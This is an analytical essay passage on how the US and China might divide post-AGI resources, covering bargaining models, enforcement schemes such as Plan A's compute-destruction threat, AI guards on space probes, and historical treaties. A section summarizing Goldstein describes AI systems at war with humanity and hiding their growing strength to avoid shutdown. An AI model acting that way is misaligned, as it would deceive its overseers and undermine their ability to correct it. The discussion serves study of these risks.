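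One side may also delay an agreement because its prospects look better the longer no news arrives. *Voting behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Ginzburg, 2024) models two factions that must both approve a project that has a cost for each of them but benefits only one, and nobody knows which one yet. News that A is the winner tends to arrive sooner than news that B is, so the longer they hear nothing, the more pessimistic A becomes. B waits until A is about to withdraw its support. If news arrives in the meantime, the loser blocks the project for good.

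Suppose the project costs each faction 0.3, the benefit is 1, the factions start with equal chances, and early news can only favour A. Approving the project immediately is worth 0.2 to each faction. If neither minds waiting, B can raise its expected gain to 0.29 by holding out, but A's falls to zero and there is a 29% chance that the project never happens. Ginzburg finds that a deadline often helps. The factions can't renegotiate who gets what, but states could also speed up the talks by offering better terms.

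### What if the parties don't fear risk, or don't know the prize?

The timing argument depends on risk aversion. If both countries valued each additional unit as much as the last, there would be almost no surplus to lose by waiting. A shared risk of catastrophe would create a surplus even then, but its size would not depend on who was ahead, so the reason to hurry would be the danger of racing before they agreed.

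The parties can agree before they know how much there will be to divide. Forethought describes two people who will each receive either 100 units or 10, with equal probability. One is indifferent to risk, and the other, who has logarithmic utility, is more cautious. They agree that the cautious person will give the other 30 units if the prize is large and receive 8 if it is small. This raises the value of the cautious person's gamble from the equivalent of 31.6 guaranteed units to 35.5, and the other's from 55 to 66. They can make this trade only before they learn how large the prize is.

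### When both sides think they will probably win

The proof also assumes that the parties agree on the odds. If each thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, whether any deal is acceptable to both depends on how much they fear losing.

| How each side values resources | Least each would accept | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Every unit equally | 70% | None, since the demands exceed the total by 40% |
| By their square root | 49% | 2% |
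| By their logarithm, as in Forethought's model | 6.3% | 87% |

In the middle case, four times the resources are worth twice as much, and no deal is acceptable to both sides if each puts its chance of winning above about 71%.

Optimism can delay a deal even when one is possible. Suppose both sides will release a new model next year, and they agree that the side with the better model will then have a 90% chance of winning the race. Each is 75% sure that its own model will be better, so each puts its chance of winning at 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. After the releases, Nash's rule would give the side with the better model 88.5% and the other 11.5%. With logarithmic utility, each side values this prospect as highly as 5,315 guaranteed units, so neither will accept an even split of 5,000 each today. They wait, although each would accept far less than 5,000 if the only alternative were to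 race.

Yıldız has studied this cause of delay, in which each party expects events to prove it right. But in *Bargaining without a Common Prior*, Yıldız proves that parties agree immediately if they will stay optimistic for long enough, because neither can hope for much from an opponent who will be just as demanding later. The theorem does not include outside options, so it applies only loosely to a race.

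The two sides could avoid the delay by betting on the releases. Suppose they sign a contract today that gives 75% to the side with the better model and 25% to the other. Each side would value the contract at about 5,700 units, more than it expects to get by waiting. Yıldız's 2002 paper shows that, in general, such side bets can remove the reason for delay. But governments would have to be willing to bet a large part of the universe on a benchmark result.

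### Signing before understanding what is at stake

A party can insure itself sensibly only if it knows roughly what it would be giving up. Forethought gives the example of Russia in the 1990s, when the government gave every citizen a voucher for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they quickly sold their vouchers for very little. A few insiders ended up with much of the wealth. People who made a similar mistake with claims to space might never recover, because AI could by then have made their labour worthless.

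A country that accepts half of space and later learns that it would have won everything has no more cause for complaint than someone who bought fire insurance and never had a fire. The worry is instead that its leaders will later realize they reasoned badly, even given what they knew at the time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that AI could enforce a treaty indefinitely, even if both sides came to regret it.

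A deal could also give an autocracy permanent control of its share. One critic of plans like the AI Futures Project's fears that China's settlement of its part of space could give a dictator power over as many as 10^52 future people. But without a deal, the autocracy might win the race and take everything. If each side is equally likely to win, an equal split would guarantee the autocracy half instead of giving it a 50% chance of everything. Someone who finds any permanent dictatorship intolerable should oppose this, while someone who mainly fears having nowhere to escape to should welcome it. Forethought favours the split, partly because two systems could compete and trade. It also suggests that a deal could forbid uses of resources that others consider seriously wrong.

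*Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (finm, 2026) summarizes Forethought's argument, and its readers proposed other kinds of early deal. OscarD would prefer a jointly built superintelligence that gives weight to both countries' values, because two separate camps might threaten or fight each other. Michael Dickens thinks that if the countries can cooperate at all, they should agree not to build superintelligence until there is broad consensus that they know how to do it safely.

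### Caps, escape clauses and short terms

Forethought suggests limiting how much anyone can commit, for example to 10% of what they eventually own. In its two-country case, the winner would give the loser a tenth of its 10,000 units. At even odds, each country would value this deal as much as about 3,000 guaranteed units, compared with 100 for racing without a deal and 5,000 for an equal split. Measured in utility, the capped deal provides 87% of the gain from an equal split, because most of the benefit comes from not being left with almost nothing. But it would do much less to stop the race, since the winner would still have nine times as much as the loser.

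The parties could also agree to void the deal if a future AI model, chosen in advance, concluded that they had misjudged it. Courts already release people from contracts they signed under duress or by mistake. But whoever wins the race will want to call the deal a mistake, so the model would have to judge the deal by what the parties could have known when they signed it. Owen Cotton-Barratt, another of finm's readers, would go further and have the parties agree only on general principles, leaving wiser successors to work out the terms. This avoids naive terms but leaves more for the parties to dispute once they know who is stronger.

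Another option is to sign for a limited period, such as 20 years, and then renegotiate. States design most of their agreements to expire, according to *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment* (Koremenos 2019). *Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005), which studied a random sample of treaties, found that states use limited terms more when the future is uncertain and when they are more averse to risk.

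The 1962 International Coffee Agreement, which set export quotas, shows the appeal of a limited term. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their large shares, while many African countries with fast-growing production wanted flexibility. Limiting the agreement's term satisfied both groups, and later agreements changed the quotas. Brazil's share fell from 39.2% in the 1962 agreement to 30.8% in the 1983 agreement.

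In a race for AI, renegotiation could do far more damage. Suppose two equal countries sign a short-term deal, and by the time it expires one of them has a 90% chance of winning. If almost all the resources are still undivided, that country then gets 88.5% under Nash's rule. Before they know which country it will be, each values this prospect at about 3,200 units, compared with 5,000 for a permanent equal split. If the likely winner's chance is 99% instead, the value falls to about 1,200. Forethought adds that the countries may race for a stronger position as the expiry date approaches, which could make the first deal break down too.

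Fixed terms avoid this loss only if they survive the shift in power. *Peace in the Face of Uncertainty* (2024) models two groups whose future armaments are partly random, and finds that no fixed division can guarantee peace if the uncertainty is too large. The same is true in Forethought's model. A country with a 95% chance of winning would need at least 63% of the resources to prefer the deal to racing, so if either country might later reach that chance, no division made in advance can give both of them enough.

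## Why would the winner keep the agreement?

A division agreed while nobody knows who will win has to hold after one side discovers that it could take everything. The poker players had a site to pay out the agreed amounts, but states have no authority above them to enforce a deal. Political scientists call this a commitment problem, because a party that will be stronger later cannot bind itself now to a deal it will then want to break. They have studied it mainly as a cause of war.

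### Why states fight when a deal would suit both

War destroys things the two sides could have shared, so there is normally some settlement both would prefer to fighting. James Fearon set out the standard version of this bargaining model of war in 1995 and asked why states sometimes fight anyway. Two of his answers were disagreement about who would win and the commitment problem. In 2006, Robert Powell showed that large, rapid shifts in power lie behind several kinds of conflict that had seemed to have separate causes.

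A two-period example shows how this happens. Two states hold 20 units between them today, as in Forethought's model, and new technology will make another 10,000 available in the next period. Either state can start a war in either period. War destroys a fifth of everything, and the winner takes the rest. One state has a 50% chance of winning today but only a 5% chance in the next period, because its rival is about to complete a powerful AI.

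If the declining state is indifferent to risk, attacking today is worth

0.5 × 0.8 × 10,020 = 4,008 units

If the declining state waits, going to war will be worth only 0.05 × 0.8 × 10,000, or 400 units, and the rising state will have no reason to concede more than that. Even if the rising state also hands over all 20 units today, peace is worth only 420 to the declining state. The declining state therefore attacks, although both states would have preferred to divide everything equally and get 5,010 units each. The rising state would promise an equal division, but the declining state knows that its rival will not need to keep the promise.

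In general, let T be the units available today, F the units available later, p1 and p2 the declining state's chances of winning now and later, and d the fraction a war destroys. The declining state attacks if

p1(1 − d)(T + F) > T + p2(1 − d)F

A rising state can prevent an attack if it has enough to offer today. If the two states had 10,000 units today and another 10,000 later, an attack would be worth 8,000, and the rising state could prevent it by giving up 7,600 units today. In a race for AI, the prize may be hundreds of times larger than everything the states now own, so they have almost nothing to offer in comparison.

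The rising state might also bargain less harshly later. Avoiding a war in the second period would save 2,000 units, which the two states might share equally. Peace would then be worth the following amounts to the declining state, compared with 4,008 for attacking today:

| Its later chance of winning | Rival concedes the minimum | They share the saving |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,020 | 5,020 |
| 40% | 3,220 | 4,220 |
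| 30% | 2,420 | 3,420 |
| 5% | 420 | 1,420 |

If they share the saving, peace holds as long as the declining state's chance stays above about 37%.

Fear of losing makes peace even more likely. With Forethought's logarithmic utility, and 1 unit for the loser, the declining state would value an attack today the same as about 90 guaranteed units. If it waited and the rising state later bargained by Nash's rule, it would get about 850 units even if its chance of winning a war had fallen to 5%, so it would wait. But if its chance fell to 0.1% and its rival could win without losses, Nash's rule would give it only about 23 units, so it would attack now. A large shift in power therefore need not cause a war, but the expectation that one state will gain a decisive strategic advantage probably would.

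### When the rising side is an AI

Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model to a conflict between people and AI systems. It considers systems that have goals that conflict with ours, can reason strategically and are about as powerful as humanity. It leaves out much weaker systems because they pose little danger, and much stronger ones because they would have as little reason to bargain with us as we have to bargain with ants.

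Goldstein expects the two sides to disagree about who would win, because AI capabilities are hard to measure and nobody has fought such a war. The commitment problem would also be severe, because AI systems become more capable with more data and computing power, sometimes in sudden jumps, and may also learn to improve themselves. As humans' relative power declined, they would have a reason to shut the systems down while they still could, and the systems would have a reason to hide their strength.

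Enemies can sometimes limit a war by relying on focal points, which are obvious limits that each side expects the other to respect. Two states may spare each other's cities, for example, because both have cities to lose. AI systems may have no cities, civilians or territory, so Goldstein suggests giving them some territory. Other suggestions include letting AI systems take part in democratic politics and capping the growth of their capabilities.

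A cap addresses the commitment problem most directly, because people have less reason to strike early if the balance of power isn't about to change. But it would have to come soon, because at the pace of progress METR found, AI may not spend long in the range where bargaining models apply.

### Four ways to bind a future winner

Forethought considers several ways the United States and China could enforce a deal to share resources. It is unsure whether any would work, but is more hopeful than not.

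The simplest is for both countries to grow in step and retaliate against small breaches. Each has to be able to see what the other is building, and both have to care enough about future cooperation. Suppose that keeping the deal gives each country 50 units a year. A country that cheats gets 80 in the first year, after which retaliation holds both to 30. With δ as the yearly discount factor, keeping the deal is better if

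50 ≥ 80(1 − δ) + 30δ

which is true whenever δ is at least 0.6. But the deal also requires that no single breach can be decisive. If cheating might win a country all 100 units a year forever, a country with a δ of 0.95 will cheat once it sees more than a 26% chance of this. Patience hardly helps, since even a perfectly patient country would cheat at 29%. Forethought worries that a country could secretly build up the technology for such a breach.

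Growing in step also leaves little room for error. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of an American economy growing at 150% a year and a Chinese one growing at 100%. If they start out equal, after ten years the American economy is about nine times the size of the Chinese one.

Another option is for each country to build AI systems that enforce the deal whatever its own government wants. These systems could damage their own country if it broke the terms, or retaliate against the other country even if their own leaders no longer wanted to. Forethought compares the second kind to Dead Hand, the Soviet system for automatic nuclear retaliation, but expects AI to be able to match its response to the size of the breach. But each country would have to convince the other that its system worked as described, and a government that planned to cheat would want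 one that passed inspection and then did nothing.

The countries could instead build an enforcer together, such as an impartial military controlled by AI systems. Everyone would compete to capture a world police run by humans. Forethought thinks AI systems could in principle be tamper-proof, with motives that both countries could check because they had designed the systems together. This would require a reliable way to read an AI system's motives, which nobody has yet. If the check failed, the countries would have given an army to a system that neither of them controlled.

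Finally, the rivals could develop frontier AI jointly, as Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib proposed in 2025. If both have the same models, a breakthrough doesn't shift power from one to the other. Forethought sees a partial precedent in the European Union, whose members merged their trade policies, and many of their currencies, partly to make war between them less likely. But this took decades, and the leader in an AI race would have to share its lead immediately. Either partner could also copy the models and leave, and the country with more chips would then pull ahead again.

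### How Plan A would work

*AI 2040: Plan A*, the scenario from the AI Futures Project, combines several of these ideas. In it, the United States and China make their deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. The plan assumes that each side will cheat if it can.

The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new chips, which is feasible because only a few companies can design or make them. They then locate existing chips by checking sales records and looking for huge data centres, which are easy to see. Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could find 98.5% of existing chips. The chips they find go to data centres that the other side can inspect and monitor. A country that hid the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage from them, so the plan has to succeed within roughly that time.

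In the scenario co-written by Daniel Kokotajlo, companies publish their AI research, and both countries raise a shared limit on capabilities at the same pace. In the mid-2030s the countries pause when AI is about as capable as the best human experts, and they use those systems to work on making superintelligence safe. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, estimate that the monitoring hardware would initially cost under $10 billion and would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

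The pause creates its own danger, because the world keeps building chips, which would make a later intelligence explosion faster. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* works out how much faster from the plan's own figures. Computing power grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. An explosion that would have taken a year without the deal would take two weeks if the deal collapsed in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040.

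Plan A proposes enforcing the agreement through "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia, within China's reach, and China would put its own in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless they kept receiving encrypted messages from the rival country. If one country broke the deal, the other could stop sending the messages and destroy the data centres. Countries would accept this vulnerability as part of the deal, whereas under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction they are vulnerable to sabotage whether or not they agree to it.

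### Would anyone press the button?

The threat works only if the other country detects a breach and responds before the cheating country has superintelligence or has moved its models elsewhere. Even a few days' delay could be too long. Forethought is even more worried that the other country would choose not to respond. If China destroyed the American data centres, it would expect to lose its own. Both countries would then be left with the pre-deal chips that the plan has them keep in storage, out of each other's reach. China would have far fewer of these, so its computing power would fall from about half of America's to about a tenth.

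If the United States cheated, China would have a better chance in the race that followed by leaving the data centres standing. If it did destroy them, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up most of the physical economy, to prevent the United States from rebuilding quickly. China would carry out its threat to destroy the data centres only if it feared losing control of AI more than losing the race. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems decide whether to carry it out, which would require both countries to trust those systems.

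Countries could instead stop building chips and let software improve slowly. That would leave less computing power for a sudden race, but software leaks to secret projects more easily than hardware does. Forethought leans towards starting this way, because a country would find it easier to add chips later than to destroy ones it already has.

The deal also shifts power while it lasts. China has good reason to sign, because it would nearly catch up in computing power and could read all the published research. But the United States would lose relative power, which gives it a reason to refuse. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the United States is least likely to accept the terms China would find most attractive, while China would see a deal that preserved a decisive American lead as containment. Friedman adds that monitoring can reveal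 a breach but can't give either state a reason to stay in the deal as power changes. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also thinks China will reject permanent second place, and wants the United States to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to encourage a mutual deal on the pace of AI development.

Rodriguez and Cox report that Plan A's writers give it, or something like it, a 5% to 20% chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15% even if it does. Friedman cites a lower range of 3% to 15% from individual writers, along with their estimate that the agreement would have a 48% chance of collapsing or becoming seriously impaired within ten years. Using the higher range, the chance that the countries sign such a deal and it still works well a decade later is about 3% to 10%.

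### A guard on every space probe

Distance makes agreements about space even harder to enforce, as Tomasik pointed out. In its August 2026 proposal for a "nightwatchman" on every probe, Forethought imagines that Earl on Earth and Andy in the Andromeda galaxy each promise to use some resources as the other wishes. If Andy cheats from the start, Earl keeps his promise for more than two million years before he finds out. Civilizations in nearby galaxies might also learn of a conquest millions of years late, and each would prefer that another take on the burden of punishing it.

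If physics allows it, a colony might discover a way to destroy everything within reach, leaving nobody to punish the crime. A colony might also create suffering on an enormous scale. Even if only one star system in a million ever did either, a billion systems would include about a thousand that did.

Forethought therefore wants each probe to carry a superintelligent AI system that would enforce the agreement and keep a decisive strategic advantage over the colony the probe founds. The AI would monitor industry and computing there, block forbidden projects and stop any new probe from leaving without a copy of the AI on board. It could also enforce contracts such as Earl and Andy's. Otherwise, the colonists would govern themselves.

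This would solve the commitment problem between distant colonies by making every colony weaker than its guard. It would also make mistakes in the rules very hard to undo, and a flaw shared by all the guards would expose every colony. Using different designs would reduce that risk but raise the chance that at least one fails. Forethought says it would probably oppose the idea without a guarantee that the guards would enforce only a narrow set of rules.

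The guards can't protect a deal until they exist. A country that gained a decisive advantage before the first launch could write the guards' rules to suit itself, so the United States and China would still need another way to hold each other to an agreement on Earth.

### Where the talks stood in late 2026

The two governments are still far from such an agreement. After declaring in 2024 that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, they held no official talks on AI until Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to restart them, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). American officials wanted a dedicated round of talks before Xi's visit in September, but AI became one item in trade negotiations.

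The September summit produced more, including a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The United States and China also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*).

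US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a November 10 speech that the US and China would use their dialogue to share methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

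Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official account in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

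Wider rules look less likely. Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). The dispute over chips also continues. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named new American restrictions on AI chips as a test of the détente.

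An alert channel and shared tests could prevent a war that starts from a misunderstanding. They help much less with the commitment problem, because neither limits what a country can build or do once it is ahead.

The tools for monitoring a stricter deal aren't ready either. David (in Somerville) (2026) writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that if governments agreed to pause AI training today, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites. Astral Codex Ten estimated in July that the monitoring technology would take one to two years to prepare. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028, so a two-year effort starting now would finish at about the same time.

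## What happened when great powers divided newly reachable territory?

Nobody has divided the resources of space yet, but European states several times divided land that better ships or weapons had just brought within reach. They also had no world government to enforce their agreements. Spain and Portugal divided lands across the ocean in 1494 and 1529, and in 1885 a conference in Berlin set rules for claiming African coasts. In each case it matters who took part, what they could have taken without a deal, how they drew the line, whom they left out and how long the deal held.

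### Portugal's claims before Columbus

Portugal had already bargained over the Atlantic once. In the 1450s, popes gave it exclusive rights to the African coast its sailors were exploring. Castile, the largest Spanish kingdom, still claimed a right to trade there, and its ships traded there during a war over the Castilian throne from 1475 to 1479. Castile won on land and Portugal won at sea, and the peace treaty reflected both results. Isabella kept the throne of Castile and got the Canary Islands. Portugal got Guinea, the Azores, Madeira, the Cape Verde Islands and any other islands on the way from the Canaries to Guinea. In April 1480, the Portuguese king ordered his captains to seize foreign ships in those waters and throw the crews into the sea.

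In March 1493, storms forced Columbus to stop at Lisbon on the way home from his first voyage. King John II of Portugal told him the new lands were Portuguese under the earlier treaty, and then began fitting out a fleet to take them. Ferdinand and Isabella asked John to keep the fleet at home and turned to Pope Alexander VI, who came from Valencia and was a friend of Ferdinand's.

In May, Alexander granted Spain the lands beyond a north–south line 100 leagues (about 600 kilometres) west of the Azores and Cape Verde Islands, except any that a Christian ruler already held. In September, he extended the grant to lands that Spain might reach in India by sailing west. He also cancelled earlier grants to Portugal in those regions wherever Portugal had not taken possession.

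### How the line moved 270 leagues

Without a deal, Portugal and Spain could each have spoiled much of what the other wanted. Portugal had the stronger navy, according to World History Encyclopedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, and its Atlantic islands gave that navy bases near the routes home. Spain had the pope's grant, a new settlement on Hispaniola and the only crew that had made the crossing. Its ships had also disrupted Portugal's trade with Guinea in the 1470s.

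John first proposed an east–west line through the Canaries, with everything south of it going to Portugal. This would have given him every island Columbus had found, and the talks failed. In 1494, his envoys asked instead for a north–south line halfway between the Cape Verde Islands and Columbus's discoveries. They complained that the pope's line left Portuguese ships too little room. On June 7, at Tordesillas in Spain, the two sides agreed to put the line 370 leagues west of the Cape Verde Islands, so without a battle Portugal gained 270 leagues of ocean beyond the pope's line.

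Spain may have conceded those 270 leagues partly because it could do so without losing the islands Columbus had found. The historian Edward Gaylord Bourne suggests this in the introduction to Blair and Robertson's *The Philippine Islands, 1493-1803* (2004), an online edition of a collection from the early 1900s. Columbus had put the islands more than 900 leagues from the Canaries, so Spain could move the line a long way and still keep them. Portugal wanted room to sail and Spain wanted the islands, so each could give up something it cared less about, like the two sides in Tomasik's example. Fear of the Portuguese fleet probably made Spain more willing to talk, but nobody can work out how much of the concession was due to that fear.

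Neither side knew exactly what it was trading. John was sure that the extra strip contained valuable lands, and Columbus later wrote that the king had spoken of a mainland to the south. John was proved right when a Portuguese fleet reached Brazil in 1500, though he may have been lucky or may have known something he had not told Spain. The pope's line, measured from the Cape Verde Islands, would have passed east of Brazil and left all of it to Spain, but the new line gave Portugal the eastern part.

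Columbus was away on his second voyage during the talks, and his ships might already have found land that would change how much each side gained from the terms. The negotiators therefore added a temporary rule. Portugal would get any land that Spanish ships found by June 20 within the first 250 leagues, and Spain would get any they found within the next 120. After that date, the full 370 leagues would belong to Portugal. This is close to what Forethought recommends for AI, since the parties fixed their shares before they knew who would gain from them.

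The Treaty of Tordesillas allocated unknown lands much more clearly than it located the dividing line. The English extract in the University of Groningen's *The treaty of Tordesillas June 7 1494* covers lands "found and discovered already, or to be found and discovered hereafter". Within ten months, Spain and Portugal were to send ships with equal numbers of pilots and astronomers to locate the line, and to build towers wherever it crossed land. The expedition never sailed. No one could measure longitude reliably at sea, and the negotiators had not specified which of the Cape Verde Islands to measure from or how many leagues made a degree. Portugal later chose whichever island suited its claims at the time.

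### Spain sells its claim to the Moluccas

Bourne points out that neither the pope's grants nor the 1494 treaty between Spain and Portugal mentioned extending the dividing line around the globe. Many people believe the treaty divided the whole world, but it left Portugal free to explore eastwards and Spain westwards. If they met, the land would go to whichever country had found it first.

The Spanish and Portuguese met in the Moluccas, islands in present-day Indonesia that were famous for their spices. The Portuguese arrived in 1512. Ferdinand Magellan, a Portuguese navigator working for Spain, then argued that the islands would be on Spain's side if the line continued around the globe. Magellan died in the Philippines in 1521, but his remaining ships reached the Moluccas later that year.

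Experts from the two countries met on the border in 1524 and could not agree on where the line ran. A 1526 plan called for a new group of judges to confess, take communion together and swear to ignore which king they served, but it also failed to settle the matter.

By modern measurements, the line would have continued at about 133.5° east on the other side of the world. The Moluccas are at about 127° east, so they were on Portugal's side by about 6 degrees. Under the pope's original line, Portugal's margin would have been about 22 degrees. The Habele Institute notes that Portugal's negotiators did not realize in 1494 that every league they gained in the Atlantic could lose them a league in Asia.

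Spain's position without a deal was weak, whatever the islands' true longitude. Its ships could reach the Moluccas from the east, but the return voyage to Mexico was almost impossible, according to Guampedia's *Treaty of Zaragoza*. Portugal already had a fort in the islands. Charles, king of Spain and Holy Roman Emperor, also needed money for a war with France and for his coronation in Italy. In 1527, he had tried to interest Henry VIII of England in buying the islands, and an offer from Henry might have improved Charles's bargaining position.

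In April 1529, at Zaragoza, Portugal agreed to pay 350,000 ducats, or about 1.2 tonnes of gold, for Spain's claim to the Moluccas. They drew a new line 17 degrees east of the islands. Spain kept the right to buy its claim back at the same price, and Portugal promised not to build any more forts there in the meantime. The ban on new forts was a sensible response to the commitment problem, because the right to buy the claim back would be worth little if Portugal had made the islands impossible to take.

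The contract also provided for a refund if experts later established who had been right. Charles kept the money, even though the islands Portugal had paid for were on its own side of the line.

The agreement worked less well in the Philippines, which were also on Portugal's side of the new line. Charles's son, Philip II, decided to take them anyway. Andrés de Urdaneta, a friar and experienced navigator, warned Philip that the treaty applied to the Philippines and suggested finding a respectable excuse for the voyage, such as rescuing lost sailors. The conquest began in 1565. Portugal put up no effective resistance, which Bourne links to the islands' lack of spices.

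Portuguese settlers moved far beyond the Tordesillas line in Brazil. In 1750, Spain and Portugal abandoned both lines. Portugal recognised Spain's claim to the Philippines, and Spain accepted Portugal's expansion in Brazil. The Tordesillas agreement had formally lasted 256 years, but by then each country had crossed the lines wherever the other was not prepared to stop it.

### Countries that had not signed

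France, England and the Netherlands had never agreed to stay out of the lands that Spain and Portugal divided between themselves. French ships were trading regularly with Brazil before 1515 and had reached Sumatra by 1529. According to a story of uncertain origin, repeated in Guampedia's *Treaty of Tordesillas*, Francis I of France demanded to see the will in which Adam had excluded him from a share of the world.

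Charles considered buying the French off by letting them trade in the Indies if they gave up exploring there. French negotiators signed an article to this effect, but Spain never accepted it, partly because Portugal objected. Spain then gave way in stages:

| Year | Other party | What Spain conceded |
|---|---|---|
| 1559 | France | An oral understanding that violence in distant seas would not break the peace in Europe |
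| 1604 | England | An ambiguous article that England read as permission to trade in the Indies and Spain read as a ban |
| 1609 | The Netherlands | Twelve years of trade in places that Spain did not actually hold |
| 1648 | The Netherlands | Public recognition of the right to trade and hold territory in both the East and West Indies |

These concessions roughly followed the growth of the other countries' sea power. In 1559, France won only the freedom to act at its own risk, which left French and Spanish ships to fight over whatever they could take. By 1640, the Dutch had driven the Portuguese out of the islands that Portugal had paid Spain for. The newcomers then tried to set up their own monopolies.

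A division of space between the United States and China would have the same weakness. A third country that could launch its own probes would have no reason to respect the division unless the first two could stop the launch or had offered that country a share.

### What the Berlin Conference decided

Europeans drew most of the map of Africa outside the Berlin Conference, though the conference is known as the meeting where they drew it. The German chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, hosted representatives of 14 states from November 15, 1884, to February 26, 1885. They aimed to agree on free trade in the Congo basin and free navigation on the Congo and Niger rivers, according to the German Federal Foreign Office's *General Act of the Berlin West Africa Conference, 26 February 1885*.

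The treaty they signed, reproduced in "The World and Japan" Database's *General Act of the Berlin Conference on West Africa, 26 February 1885*, sets rules on trade, rivers, the slave trade and new coastal claims, but it does not divide the continent. Governments settled most borders in separate treaties, many of them later. Britain and Germany divided much of East Africa in 1886 and 1890, and Britain and France settled their borders in much of West Africa by 1898. The popular belief that the conference divided Africa has some basis, because several governments negotiated over the Congo on its sidelines and recognised a huge territory there under King Leopold II of Belgium.

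European states controlled about 10% of Africa in 1870 and about 90% by 1914. Africans still governed most of the interior at the time of the Berlin Conference of 1884–85. Quinine, steamboats and better guns had recently made it much easier for Europeans to go there and stay.

### How effective occupation rewards speed

Article 34 of the General Act required any signatory that took a new stretch of African coast, or declared a protectorate over one, to notify the other signatories so that they could object. Article 35 required a state that occupied new coastal territory to establish enough authority there to protect existing rights and, where it applied, freedom of trade. Under this rule of effective occupation, a claim depends on actual control, and a papal grant or an explorer's flag is not enough.

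The powers disagreed about how strict the rule should be. Germany, which was new to Africa, wanted claims to depend on real political control, and Lumen Learning's *The General Act of the Conference* describes a sharp dispute with France over this. Britain claimed large areas it barely governed, and it kept protectorates out of Article 35. Each government favoured the version that made its own claims look strongest, much as the people in bargaining experiments appealed to whichever idea of fairness suited them.

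Any rule that gives land to the first occupier encourages states to occupy it early. Suppose a stretch of coast will be worth 200 units once trade develops there in 30 years, and occupying it costs 10 units a year until then. Ignoring interest, a state with no rivals would wait 30 years and gain the full 200. A state with an equal rival has to get there first, and it can go up to 20 years early without making a loss. One of them therefore occupies the coast in year 10 and spends 200 units holding it, which cancels the entire gain. This is another case of rent dissipation.

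A looser rule would avoid this problem, but states would still rush to make claims. If sending a notice were enough, both states would claim the coast immediately, and the land would go to whichever sent its notice first. Similarly, in space, a rule that awards a star system to the first working probe would encourage the free-for-all that Forethought describes, while a rule that accepts claims without a probe would give everything to whoever filed first.

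It is hard to say how much the Berlin rule sped up the scramble for Africa. Germany had claimed several territories in 1884 before the conference began, so the rush was already under way. The rule also covered only the coasts, and Lumen Learning notes that European states later claimed many inland areas without demonstrating control of them.

Powerful states could still invoke effective occupation inland when it helped them. Portugal claimed a belt of territory across southern Africa to connect Angola with Mozambique. Britain replied that Portugal did not control the land between the two colonies, and in January 1890 it demanded that Portuguese forces leave the disputed areas. Portugal could not fight Britain, so it withdrew.

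The European signatories avoided war with each other in Africa for almost 30 years. They came close in 1898, when a French expedition of fewer than 200 men met a much larger British-led army at Fashoda on the upper Nile, and France backed down. In 1914, the First World War spread to the colonies despite the General Act's provisions for keeping the Congo basin neutral. The winners then took over Germany's colonies. The borders have lasted much longer than the empires because most independent African states agreed in 1964 to keep them.

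### How closely did the shares follow power?

Bargaining theory would predict that the weaker side retreats, as Portugal did in 1890 and France did in 1898. Leopold's success is harder to explain. He claimed the Congo for himself and received more than two million square kilometres, although he had no army that could have held it against Britain, France or Germany. The larger powers each preferred him to a strong rival, and he promised all of them free trade. Portugal also kept Angola and Mozambique, even though Britain could have taken both. A weak party can apparently do well when the strong ones block each other, as the poker players with the fewest chips did in deals among three or more players.

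Three well-known agreements can't establish a general law. All three came from talks that succeeded, so they don't show how often rivals fought over new land instead. The selection also leaves out places such as Antarctica, where states set their claims aside. And nobody can observe what Spain or Portugal would have ended up with without their 1494 deal, so any comparison with what they got under it involves guesswork.

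Across the three cases, the powers were much more consistent in how they treated people who had nothing to bargain with. Alexander's grant protected only the existing possessions of Christian rulers. The negotiators at Tordesillas took no account of local populations or their borders. Portugal paid Spain, not the islanders, for the Moluccas. In the Philippines, Spanish officials counted about 668,000 people in tribute-paying households by 1591, according to figures in Blair and Robertson.

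No African government took part in the Berlin Conference. The Ottoman Empire, which ruled present-day Libya, was the closest to one among the participants. Under Article 34, a state had to notify the other signatories of a new claim, but not the people whose land it was claiming.

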